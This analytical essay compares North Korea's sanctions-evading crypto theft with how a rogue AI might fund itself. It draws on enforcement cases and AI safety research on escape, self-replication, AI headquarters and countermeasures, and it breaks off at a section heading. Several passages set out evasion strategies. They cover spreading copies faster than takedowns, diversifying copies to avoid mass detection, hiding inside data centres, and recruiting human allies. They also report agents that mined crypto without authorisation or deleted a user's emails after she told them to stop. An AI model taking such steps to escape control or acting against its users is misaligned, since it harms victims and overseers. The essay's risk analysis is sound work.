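# North Korea and a rogue AI as fundraisers under sanctions: where the comparison holds and where it fails

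## What is being compared, and what would a difference have to show?

North Korea is under some of the heaviest economic sanctions in the world, and for about a decade its government has made up part of the lost income by stealing cryptocurrency, now worth billions of dollars in total. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence worry that an AI system that escaped its developers' control might also try to raise money. It would need money mainly to pay for the computers it runs on, and it wouldn't have access to banks. If a poor and isolated state can raise billions by stealing cryptocurrency, perhaps a capable AI could too.

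No published work seems to develop this comparison fully. Blockchain analysts and sanctions specialists know the North Korean side, a fairly small group of AI safety researchers has written about the rogue AI side, and the two groups rarely cite each other. The terms therefore need careful definition before the comparison can support any conclusions.

### Sanctions, and money that needs no bank

Sanctions legally ban others from trading with, paying or holding property for a named state, person or organisation. When the US Treasury names a North Korean bank, its managers in Pyongyang can ignore the order, but a bank in New York or Frankfurt must refuse the transfer and freeze any balance it holds. Most international payments pass through a limited number of such institutions, which must verify their customers' identities (the "know your customer" rule) and can lose their licences if they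 break the law. Sanctions that bind these institutions therefore shut the target out of most world trade.

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a 2026 industry survey (DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name), describes how the country's options for raising money narrowed. The UN Security Council began tightening limits on its exports, banking and trade after its first nuclear test in 2006, and by 2017 its export revenue had collapsed. Meanwhile, the state's hackers had tried robbing banks, most famously the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016. But the SWIFT network, through which banks send each other payment orders, has central controls, and its members tightened security after that theft, which made it difficult to repeat at scale.

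Cryptocurrency has no equivalent of SWIFT. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It records balances against addresses, which are strings of characters with no name attached. Each address has a private key, a secret number too long to guess, and a wallet stores these keys rather than the coins. To send coins, the holder signs the transfer with the key, and the network's computers check the signature but not the sender's identity. Anyone who has the key can therefore spend the coins, even if they stole it, and normally no one can reverse a transfer once the network has accepted it.

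There are two large exceptions. Many owners leave their coins with an exchange, a company that holds the keys for its customers and checks their identities, as a bank does. A stablecoin, a cryptocurrency pegged to a currency such as the dollar, has an issuer that can usually freeze it in anyone's wallet. Bitcoin and ether, the two biggest cryptocurrencies, have no issuer.

A key is a piece of text, so a computer program can hold one just as a person can. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes cryptocurrency as a pathway into the economy for AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out long tasks by itself. The article covers a paper from a research team affiliated with Alibaba, which caught an agent attempting unauthorised mining (earning new coins by contributing computing power to the network) during training.

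### What counts as a rogue AI

The AI researcher David Krueger, writing in Fortune (2026), counts an episode of that kind as rogue AI, along with one in which an agent kept deleting its user's emails while she told it to stop. His use of the term is reasonable but too broad for this comparison, because in those cases a company or a user still owned the machine and could switch it off. A rogue AI in the narrower sense acts for its own ends, and no person or organisation controls it.

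A rogue AI would consist mainly of a file containing its weights, the very large set of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the file and enough compute (processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips) can start a running instance, or copy. Many copies can run from one file at once, but each occupies hardware that somebody owns, so the AI will have to pay for machine time unless it steals it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines autonomous replication as a set of abilities. It lists making money to fund operations first, followed by acquiring computing resources, installing copies on new systems and adapting to countermeasures.

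### An outlaw, and no listed target

It would be natural to say that a rogue AI would be "under sanctions". Strictly it would not, and the difference has consequences.

Sanctions apply to persons in the legal sense, meaning human beings, companies, states and their agencies. A person on a sanctions list can still own property, including frozen property. It can also hire a lawyer, apply for permission to make a particular payment, and petition to come off the list. North Korea also has embassies and a seat at the United Nations. No country's law yet treats an AI as a person, so a rogue AI could not legally own property, be a party to a contract or open an account in its own name, and a sanctions office would have no legal person to list.

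The nearest precedents support this. After some $624 million was stolen from the Ronin Network in March 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned the thieves' wallet by linking it to a North Korean group. The Treasury also sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes coins to hide where they came from, but in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) a US appeals court held that the service's unalterable code was not property that the Treasury could block, because nobody could own it. Weights that nobody controls are a slightly different case, because the developer would presumably still claim them, but a government that wanted to ban dealings with a rogue AI would probably have to write a new rule.

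Until it did, the AI's exclusion would come mostly from ordinary law. Stolen money still belongs to the victim. Anyone who knowingly helps to move it is laundering, which means moving stolen funds so that their origin is harder to trace. A customer without an identity cannot pass an identity check. "Outlaw AI" is a fair name for something in this position, in the old sense of a being outside the law's protection with whom nobody may lawfully deal. But a person who sold something to the AI believing it to be human might break no law.

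Outlaw status also deprives the authorities of some enforcement tools. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that launches a pyramid scheme by smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and pays out automatically. If the agent also ran on a decentralised network, the paper argues, nobody could take down either of them, and there would be no clear recourse through confiscation or prosecution. This seems right about prosecution, since there is no one to put on trial, but it goes too far on confiscation, because a stablecoin issuer can freeze an address without knowing who or what holds the key. The lack of legal standing also hurts the AI, which cannot go to court when someone cheats it.

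### North Korea's record, and how anyone knows it

In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (30 October 2026), TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for investigators, counts about $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. The Ukrainian outlet Finance.ua, in *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*, compares the 2026 figure with a UN estimate of North Korea's whole economic output in 2023. That estimate is $16.45 billion, so the 2026 thefts equal nearly half of it.

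Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the total, and the other 95 average about $39 million each. The largest, about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance, took place the day before TRM published. Without it, the 2026 figure would be roughly $1 billion, compared with about $2 billion in 2025.

Nobody outside Pyongyang has seen North Korea's accounts, so analysts who see a theft on the public ledger have to judge who did it. Elliptic, a competitor of TRM, says that attribution is "not an exact science". SecurityWeek (2025) reported that the firm and its peers combine blockchain tracing, known laundering habits and intelligence sources. In the Binance case, according to Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*, TRM recognised small withdrawals from Tornado Cash that funded the operator's wallet, preparations that began long before the theft, and signatures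 that the thieves had collected in advance and used in one burst. It had found similar features in a theft from the KelpDAO platform in April 2026. The laundering, however, did not resemble what followed the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. TRM still had "high confidence" in its attribution, and the FBI soon blamed the same North Korean group, which it calls TraderTraitor.

North Korea denies involvement in the Binance hack. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation", and the government has mostly denied earlier attacks too (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack*). Outsiders cannot fully check the attributions because part of the evidence is secret. But the comparison with an AI does not require every attribution to be correct. Without Binance, TRM's total would still be about $6.4 billion, half the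 full figure.

Totals also differ between firms, for reasons that have little to do with North Korea:

- *Small thefts.* The independent researcher Taylor Monahan, whose count the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* uses, arrives at $6.75 billion in 263 incidents between 2016 and early 2026. TRM's figure for the years before 2026 is $5.4 billion by subtraction, and its whole list to the end of October 2026 has only 100 entries. Hundreds of thefts from individuals and small projects never reach the mainstream tallies.
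- *Doubtful and unreported cases.* Elliptic knows of many thefts with some North Korean hallmarks and too little evidence to count, and supposes that victims keep others quiet, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency this year* (2025). Both would push the true figure up.
- *Prices.* TRM valued the Binance haul at $6.36 billion when it left the exchange and at $6.23 billion when it wrote its report, a gap that EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026) records. For older thefts, with years of price swings behind them, the choice of date matters far more.

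Estimates from different sources can differ widely. In December 2022 South Korea's spy agency put five years of North Korean thefts at 1.5 trillion won, a little over a billion dollars. The series in Finance.ua, which uses figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis up to 2025 and from TRM for 2026, lists $1.65 billion for 2022 alone. Trend lines that combine different sources therefore call for caution, although the leap in 2026 comes almost entirely from Binance and would appear under any method.

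These figures all measure gross theft (the market value of the stolen assets at the time of the theft), not income.

### The inference, premise by premise

The columnist Matt Levine has given the popular version. In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now* (2025), Levine joked that if the humans in a science-fiction novel asked their superintelligent machine how to make money, the answer one would hope for is "steal everyone's crypto". Put more soberly, and with North Korea as the evidence, the argument runs:

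1. An actor shut out of the legal financial system has raised billions of dollars by stealing cryptocurrency.
2. A rogue AI would be shut out in a similar way.
3. A rogue AI would be similarly skilled at the theft.
4. Therefore a rogue AI could raise billions of dollars too.

The claim that North Korea "raised" billions could refer to what it took or to what it could spend. It certainly took billions. Its usable proceeds, meaning what remains to spend after freezes, seizures, fees and price losses, are smaller, and no outsider knows the amount well. If the usable share is small, the comparison supports a smaller estimate of what a rogue AI could raise, even before accounting for how AIs differ from states.

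There is real evidence of AI hacking skill, but it doesn't quite match the skill North Korea has mostly relied on. Researchers at University College London and the University of Sydney have built an agent that finds and exploits flaws in smart contracts without help, and The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025) reports that such a system can turn a profit. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. But most of North Korea's money did not come from exploiting flawed code. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* finds that over nearly a decade the way in "has almost always been people": fake recruiters, fake investors, an engineer who is tricked into opening a malicious file. An AI may well be good at deceiving people too, but that is a separate ability, and a demonstration on smart contracts does not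 establish it.

The deeper problem is that the list leaves out a premise. Its fourth line follows from the first three only if North Korea needed nothing but skill to make its thefts pay. A rogue AI would share North Korea's exclusion from the banks, but that exclusion isn't what made the thefts profitable. North Korea also has several things that a rogue AI would start without: a territory that no foreign police force can enter, operators who are safe inside it, neighbours willing to ignore what it does, and human brokers, people or firms who charge a fee to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money outside a public exchange.

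The missing premise can also fail in the other direction. An AI could have thousands of copies working at once and act faster than any human team, and it might have skills that people would pay for honestly. If those advantages are big enough, an estimate based on North Korea's record would be too low.

### METR's case that money would not be the obstacle

The main argument that a rogue AI could support itself financially comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, and does not draw on the North Korean case. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) asked how a large population of uncontrolled AI agents might establish itself. The model weights would have to escape their developer's control. The agents would then have to make money, spend it on compute to run more copies, and survive attempts to shut them down. Clymer,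 Wijk and Barnes had expected revenue to be a serious barrier. After looking at possible sources of revenue, such as a share of existing email fraud, and at the chips it might buy, they concluded that there was no decisive barrier to large scale.

The finding of "no decisive barrier" carries some weight because they started out expecting the opposite, but it is modest. It would still hold if the world shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply and kept their income to a small fraction of a large company's. The finding therefore allows for an AI matching North Korea, but doesn't establish how much an AI could raise.

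METR's later work concerns how a rogue AI might start, before it needs to raise money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with the companies' participation. The assessment concluded, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, that those agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. That makes a rogue AI a less remote prospect than it was in 2024. The finding has little bearing on fundraising, because agents hidden inside a company can run on the company's hardware and the company pays for the electricity.

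Other researchers hold similar views on escape but are vaguer about money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that models already show many components of autonomous replication and that the remaining barriers could be overcome within a few model generations. It also argues that, among many variants, the copies that earn more efficiently and hide better would crowd out the rest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes people deliberately releasing a self-copying agent from an agent copying itself on its own initiative, and grants that the second scenario faces additional barriers. If an agent got past them, it argues, the result would be a spreading population that "no one owns" and that has no single off switch. An AI running on machines it had broken into would also pay no rent, so it could grow for a while without income.

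### Four stages, and a test for differences

Since the open question is how much, it helps to follow the money. Fundraising by theft has four stages.

- **Take.** The actor gets control of somebody else's coins.
- **Keep.** It holds on to them while issuers freeze, police seize and prices move.
- **Convert.** It exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, the step known as cash-out.
- **Spend.** It turns the money into the things it wanted: missile parts and fuel in North Korea's case, compute in an AI's.

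The sums at each stage can differ greatly. Eight days after the Binance theft, Elliptic estimated that $6.43 billion had been taken, $2.85 billion frozen and a "negligible amount" cashed out (The Block, *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin*, 2026).

A state differs from a computer program in countless ways, most of them irrelevant here. A difference matters only if it changes how much money gets through at one of the four stages. For example, North Korea's police will not arrest its hackers. This might matter a great deal, but the comparison has to show whether it lets the hackers take more money, keep more of it, or do neither.

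Even a difference that changes one stage may not change the final sum. In an invented example, an actor steals $2 billion a year, loses half to freezes, and knows brokers who can handle $300 million a year. It ends up with $300 million, less fees. If it doubles its thefts or avoids every freeze, it still ends up with the same amount, plus more cryptocurrency that it cannot use. A second set of brokers with the same capacity would bring in another $300 million a year, less fees. So an AI that stole twice as much as North Korea would raise no more money if theft was never the bottleneck. An AI that could pay for compute directly in cryptocurrency might do better than North Korea even if it stole half as much, because it could skip the brokers.

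The quantity to estimate is therefore the fundraising ceiling, the most that an actor could turn into usable proceeds in a year, given its targets, its losses and the response it provokes. The definition includes the response because exchanges, issuers and police who are alarmed by a large theft will make the next one harder to carry out and its proceeds harder to keep and convert. They may well be more alarmed by an AI than by North Korea.

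## Does an AI need a territory to keep its machines and operators safe?

North Korea's territory protects its hackers. Foreign police cannot enter the place where they work, the country's nuclear-armed military discourages other governments from sending people in anyway, and hackers who stay at home need not fear arrest. An AI might need all of these protections or none of them. The record of who has gone to prison, and where the police caught them, gives some idea of which protections matter for raising money.

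### Who goes to prison

American prosecutors have publicly named some of the hackers. In 2018 they charged a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over attacks that included the robbery of Bangladesh's central bank, and in February 2021 they charged him again together with Jon Chang Hyok and Kim Il. A month later a North Korean businessman, Mun Chol Myong, appeared in an American court. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *First North Korean National Brought to the United States to Stand Trial* (2021), officials described his extradition as the first ever of a North Korean to the United States, so none of the three hackers had been extradited there before him. No arrest of any of the three seems to have been made public since.

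Mun could be arrested because he lived abroad. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *North Korean man extradited to U.S. in sanctions case* reports that he had been in Malaysia for a decade. Local police arrested him in May 2019, twelve days after a US grand jury indicted him. Prosecutors said that he used front companies and false names to get payments for North Korea past American banks, and that he had ties to the country's main intelligence agency. A Malaysian court rejected his claim that the charges were political. He eventually pleaded guilty without admitting the facts, and a judge in Washington sentenced him to the 45 months he had already served, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean National Sentenced for Money Laundering Offenses* (2023).

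Mun's case involved only $1.2 million to $1.5 million, depending on which of the department's two statements one follows. North Korea still broke off diplomatic relations with Malaysia over it, according to Radio Free Asia's *After Landmark Extradition, North Korean in US Court on Money Laundering Charges*. Neither his government's anger nor its nuclear weapons protected Mun while he was outside its territory.

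American authorities can reach helpers inside the United States even more easily. In October 2026 they charged 14 people and raided dozens of "laptop farms" in Texas, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). A laptop farm is a house or office where a helper keeps employers' laptops running, so that a North Korean working remotely under a stolen identity appears to be in America. The Texas scheme had brought in $3 million from 70 employers. In 2025 a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison.

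Cybercriminals with no state behind them risk arrest whenever they cross a border. Police in Cyprus arrested a Russian man in May 2025 over a malware campaign that prosecutors date to 2016 and 2017. He appeared in court in San Francisco in August 2026, and the case has not yet gone to trial (Infosecurity Magazine, *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers*). Italy recently extradited a Kazakh whom prosecutors accuse of extorting hospitals and schools. The FBI counts 157 extraditions in 21 months (Help Net Security, *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands*, 2026). North Korea decides who leaves the country, so it can keep its hackers away from these risks, except for the staff it posts to China and Russia.

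This protection helps North Korea raise money at the first of the four stages, the taking. A North Korean team can keep its hackers for whole careers and spend months preparing one theft, while a criminal gang can lose its best hacker if he is arrested on holiday abroad. The North Korean hackers also don't have to weigh a bigger haul against a longer prison sentence.

Territory gives much less protection to anything outside it. By late November 2026 the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion of the coins taken from Binance, and it had asked a court for permanent ownership of $1.1 billion of them to help the exchange recover its losses (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026)). Rented computers can be seized too. A North Korean campaign known as FaceStealer took more than $400 million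 in 18 months with faked video calls, and the FBI seized the cloud machines it used, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). The people who had used those machines could presumably still rent others.

The military deterrent is the hardest part to test, because no government seems to have seriously considered attacking North Korea to stop its hackers. States rarely go to war over thefts of a few billion dollars a year, and they might well hold back even if the country had no nuclear weapons. So the deterrent probably adds little to the hackers' proceeds at the present scale. It could matter more to an AI, because a government might readily storm a warehouse of computers that it believed to be running a dangerous AI, even if it would never bomb Pyongyang over stolen cryptocurrency.

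### The thief is the machine

In one narrow sense, an AI is safer than even the best-protected hacker in Pyongyang, because police can't jail it and it has no family to threaten or old age to lose.

But every copy of an AI runs on chips in a building, and the building has an owner, an address and an electricity supply. A court can order the owner to switch the machine off. A cloud company can close the account without a court order if the customer's papers turn out to be false, and a firm whose computers an AI has broken into can wipe them. When the FBI seizes a rented server, North Korea loses equipment, but an AI running on that server would lose one of its running copies.

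*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what an AI would need to get around this. It considers an AI system that covers its own costs and keeps running without people. Such a system need not have escaped, since a developer might release it on purpose for profit. The paper describes four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computers, and can shut the agent down by withdrawing them. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a single host or account. Shutting that down can disable it "irrespective of its balance", so even a rich AI at this level is less secure than a hacker working in North Korea.

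The third level removes the weak point by spreading the agent over many machines. An agent that can start new copies of itself treats each machine as disposable, because it can restart a lost copy from the same file on another machine. It loses the rent it has paid in advance, the work in progress, and anything it stored only on that machine. A skilled hacker is harder to replace, since training one takes years and that experience is lost if police make an arrest.

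Wallet keys are the awkward item in that last category. Qu and colleagues compare agents that each hold their own wallet with agents that share one, and note that whoever controls a shared wallet can cut off money to all the copies. The choice also affects how much money a seizure can take. If each copy holds its own money, authorities who seize one machine get at most that copy's savings, but the copies have more trouble pooling funds for a large purchase. If many copies can spend from a shared wallet, any one of them may expose the key. North Korea can avoid this problem by keeping its keys on a computer in Pyongyang.

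### Starting copies faster than they disappear

At the third level survival becomes a race. Qu and colleagues give the condition for winning it:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

If working new copies of the AI come online faster than somebody removes old ones, the line of copies continues even though no single copy lasts. North Korea easily meets an equivalent condition because it trains new hackers every year and none are arrested at home.

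An example with invented numbers shows how the race affects the AI's finances. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies and can start new ones each week equal to 10% of however many it then has. Starting a copy costs $3,000, and running one costs $1,000 a week.

| Copies removed per week | Number after one year | Weekly income per copy needed to stay at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 7,700 | $1,180 |
| 10% | 1,000 | $1,300 |
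| 14% | about 120 | $1,420 |

A modest change in the takedown rate greatly changes the middle column, because the difference compounds every week, but it hardly affects the last column. Replacing the lost copies adds between 18% and 42% to the running costs here, which an AI that earned well could pay. The authorities would do better to slow the launch of new copies, since at 14% a week the population shrinks however much money the AI has, unless it can also find machines faster.

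The condition is also weak. It concerns only whether the line of copies dies out, so a dozen copies that barely cover their rent would satisfy it. Qu and colleagues give a separate condition for self-funding: expected revenue must at least cover the cost of running the model, plus tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and failed attempts. The AI has to pay for replacement copies from whatever is left over. It could meet both conditions and still raise a very small fraction of what North Korea does.

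### What the self-copying experiments measured

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, provides the best evidence on how quickly an AI might start new copies without paying. In over 1,000 runs, Palisade placed an AI agent on one computer and told it to break into another, copy over a model and its supporting software, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

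Results varied widely between models. Among models whose weights anyone can download, one of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models succeeded in 16 of 48 runs and a larger one in 9 of 47. These figures exclude runs the model refused. The larger Qwen refused 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in about 7% of all its runs. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had no access to their own weights, so they tried to install the larger Qwen instead. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

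The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. On four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, one initial instruction led to three successive copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and they then stopped the experiment. In a laboratory series with the larger Qwen, the success rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

The number of attempts a copy makes therefore matters as much as its skill. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 tries on average to produce one successor, and at 81% it needs little more than one. If defenders remove a copy before it produces a successor, the number of copies falls.

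There are good reasons not to read these rates as a forecast. Each target had one easy flaw and no further defences, and nobody was trying to find and remove the copies. The agents were also following instructions. And the targets already had the right hardware, a data-centre chip or two with enough memory to hold the model. Most computers lack such chips. Those that have them mostly belong to companies that would notice strangers using them, so an AI would have to find poorly watched machines or buy or rent its own chips.

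### Losing many copies at once

The table above assumes that losing one copy doesn't change the risk to the others. With 1,000 copies and a 6% weekly risk for each, weekly losses would then nearly always fall between about 40 and 80. But whatever exposes one copy may expose others too. Copies that run from the same file have the same habits, make the same mistakes and respond in much the same way to the same input. A pattern that lets an investigator identify one, such as how it uses a rented machine or how it replies to a certain message, may give away nearly all of them.

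To continue the invented example, suppose that the takedown rate is 6% and a new detection method finds 95% of the copies in one sweep. The population drops from 1,000 to 50 and, growing by 4% a week, would need about 76 weeks to recover. If defenders find another such method every six months, the 50 copies grow to about 139 before the second sweep leaves 7. Those grow to about 19 before the third sweep leaves one. The AI almost dies out within a year, even though the condition seems to be met nearly all the time, because new copies start faster than old ones disappear in every week between sweeps.

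Arresting one hacker doesn't expose the rest in the same way, because people differ and a prisoner may not know where his colleagues are. North Korean hackers still share habits, and TRM Labs used some of those habits to connect the Binance theft to earlier ones. This helps with tracing coins, but it puts nobody in prison, because the hackers are in North Korea. I think the most valuable thing territory does is let them keep working after they have been found. An AI without a territory would normally be stopped soon after it was found, at least on any machine whose owner was willing to shut it down.

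An AI could try to make its copies less alike. At the fourth level that Qu and colleagues describe, an agent rewrites its own tools and strategies as conditions change, so copies that did this separately would diverge. But they report that self-modification is still unreliable and often damages existing abilities. A cruder way might be to install another company's model on the machines it takes over, as Claude did in the Palisade experiments. A mixed population would be harder to catch all at once, but some of its models might not share the first one's goals or hand over what they earned. Nobody seems to have measured how much copies' weaknesses overlap in practice, so the 95% in the example could be far too high or about right.

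### Could an AI build a safe site of its own?

An AI might secure a place where nobody switches it off, instead of running from machine to machine. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the fullest argument that it could in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Cold Takes. In reply to the objection that humans could simply unplug the servers, he grants that this would hinder hostile AIs but expects a large population of them to find a way round it.

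Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI with human-level abilities takes about 10^30 calculations and that running it takes 10^14 a second. The calculations used in training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the developer could use its training computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. AIs in such numbers would want what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers safely. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting it for them, and the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong because it would officially belong to humans. They might also hide inside a company's own data centre while appearing to do its work, or strike a deal with a government.

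Once a population of AIs had a headquarters, it could earn money, buy more computers and develop weapons, until humans were as reluctant to attack it as they are to attack many small countries today. It would then have a deterrent like North Korea's. Karnofsky also describes a world with few AIs, in which one AI breaks into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruits a few people and grows from there. To outsiders, it might look like a group of humans renting servers to run trading strategies.

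This is a fairly persuasive account of what hundreds of millions of capable, cooperating AIs could do, but it helps less with an AI that is still trying to raise its first money. North Korea had its territory long before it stole any cryptocurrency, whereas the AI in this scenario has to pay for its territory with the income that the territory is supposed to protect. Until then it depends on secrecy, which protects a site only until somebody finds it. Sovereignty protects the hackers in Pyongyang even though everyone knows where the city is. Secrecy also makes deterrence harder, because a threat can't discourage an attacker who doesn't know about it.

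Police can arrest the AI's human allies, which brings back a problem the AI had seemed to escape. Like the people who kept laptops running in Texas, these allies would have an address, a bank account and a reason to cooperate with prosecutors. Even an ally who had broken no law could lead investigators to the machines.

### What governments could do about it

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, examined three drastic options for getting rid of an AI that had spread around the world. He found none of them reliable (*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, 2025).

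- *Nuclear explosions in space.* The electromagnetic pulse from such a blast can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and ordinary buildings would shield many of the computers inside. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.
- *Shutting down the internet.* Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Closing all of these servers would cut most people off within about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Either measure would at best contain the AI without removing it.
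- *Sending other software after it.* One kind would multiply and use up the computers that the AI needs, and another would hunt the AI down and delete it. Vermeer considers these ideas relatively promising but highly speculative, and people might lose control of the hunter too.

These findings have limited bearing on an outlaw AI's finances. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread or soon will spread worldwide, threatens a catastrophe and can survive without human maintenance. He considers only measures the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and deliberately leaves out local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre. He thinks local measures would probably work better where the authorities can identify particular targets, and that planning with other countries beforehand would make them faster.

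Limiting an AI's income is much easier than wiping it out. Investigators who removed a few more copies each week would raise its costs and leave fewer copies at work, even if they never found the last one. No government would shut down the internet to stop a theft, so an AI that shares infrastructure with hospitals and banks has some protection against drastic measures, a little like a military deterrent. That protection wouldn't prevent a technician from closing one of its accounts.

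To shut down a rogue AI's account, a technician first has to know which account it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. An AI that passed for an ordinary criminal gang might gain time while investigators looked for people to arrest. In the invented example, a delay that lowered the weekly takedown rate from 14% to 6% would leave the AI with about 7,700 copies after a year instead of 120.

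## Would any state tolerate an outlaw AI as some tolerate North Korea?

Once investigators have found a rogue AI, it can keep running only where the owner of the machines won't switch them off, and owners normally do what their governments tell them. North Korea faces a similar problem abroad, where its workers and many of the bank accounts it uses bring in money only because some governments leave them alone.

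### What host countries do for North Korea

In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered all member states to send home, by the end of 2019, any North Korean earning money on their territory, but many stayed. A panel of UN experts reported on such breaches until April 2024, when its mandate expired after a Russian veto, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast*. China abstained, Heejin Kim reported for Reuters. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work. In its first report, MSMT complained that the lack of a monitor had weakened a system Russia "itself had previously upheld".

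The latest estimate, from MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), is that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, including 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia.

Russia actively helps North Korea evade sanctions. MSMT accuses the Russian government of creating a student visa scheme to disguise workers as students, and finds that some of these workers build military drones in Tatarstan. In early 2025 Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean workers, according to MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). One firm in Vladivostok signed up 25 IT workers for ten years and agreed to open Russian bank accounts for them.

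China's conduct looks more like deliberate inaction. Since 2023, MSMT members have given it the names, photographs, passport details and account numbers of people exchanging stolen cryptocurrency for the North Koreans. In 2024 one member also told China about four teams of North Korean IT workers on its territory. China gave no sign of having acted on any of this, though it may have followed up some of the names without telling the members. It can evidently find North Koreans when it wants to, because it sent home between 10,000 and 20,000 workers from 2023 to 2025. But about 10,000 new ones had arrived by January 2026.

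Chinese banks are harder to judge because they may not have known whose money they held. MSMT lists 18 that North Koreans have used, mostly through accounts in Chinese citizens' names. Jon Chang Hyok, one of the hackers American prosecutors charged in 2021, had an account at the Agricultural Bank of China under the name Wang Yanhong.

In South-East Asia the problem looks more like weak enforcement. Three governments complained to Cambodia in 2024 about Huione Pay, a payment company that had handled stolen cryptocurrency. Cambodia's central bank declined to renew its licence, but the company kept operating. In Laos, a team of at least eight North Korean IT workers was living in an apartment complex in the capital as recently as August 2024. Officials there may not have known about the workers or may have chosen to ignore them, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

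All this evidence comes from the United States and countries friendly to it, and MSMT credits much of it only to "MSMT Participating State information", which nobody else can check. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) raised the question of whether a team outside the UN can legitimately do this work. Still, the specialist site 38 North considered the 2025 report among the most comprehensive accounts of North Korea's cyber activity (*Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, 2025).

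North Korea's replies make the findings on workers more credible than those on hacking. It calls the hacking allegations "a fabricated story based on imagination", but it doesn't deny sending workers abroad and claims "legitimate rights" to do so under its treaties with the host countries (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026).

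### What this tolerance is worth

MSMT estimates that overseas labour earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The state takes 80 to 90% of the workers' wages. TRM Labs put that year's cryptocurrency thefts at about $2 billion, but employers pay wages willingly, so no victim is trying to recover them. Labour may therefore make up a larger share of the money North Korea can spend than of the combined total.

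The estimates are rough. MSMT estimated that IT workers alone earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, a range that may include some of the same people. Its highest headcount is about 3,200 IT workers, at home and abroad, and it estimates that those abroad earn an average of $10,000 a month. If all 3,200 earned that much, they would bring in about $380 million a year, close to the bottom of the range. Either there are more workers than the team can confirm, or the upper estimates are too high.

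An IT worker in Pyongyang may earn about as much as one in China, so it isn't obvious what North Korea gains from a host state. MSMT points to more reliable internet access and easier access to banks and local helpers. Workers who stay in North Korea rely more on helpers abroad, and can lose that help when someone is arrested. Of the four stages, a host seems to help little with taking money and more with converting it.

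An AI might benefit from similar tolerance. A host state could help by leaving the AI's machines running and letting its money through the banks. The AI wouldn't need a host state in order to steal, because it can attack an exchange from anywhere with an internet connection.

### Which motives could extend to an AI

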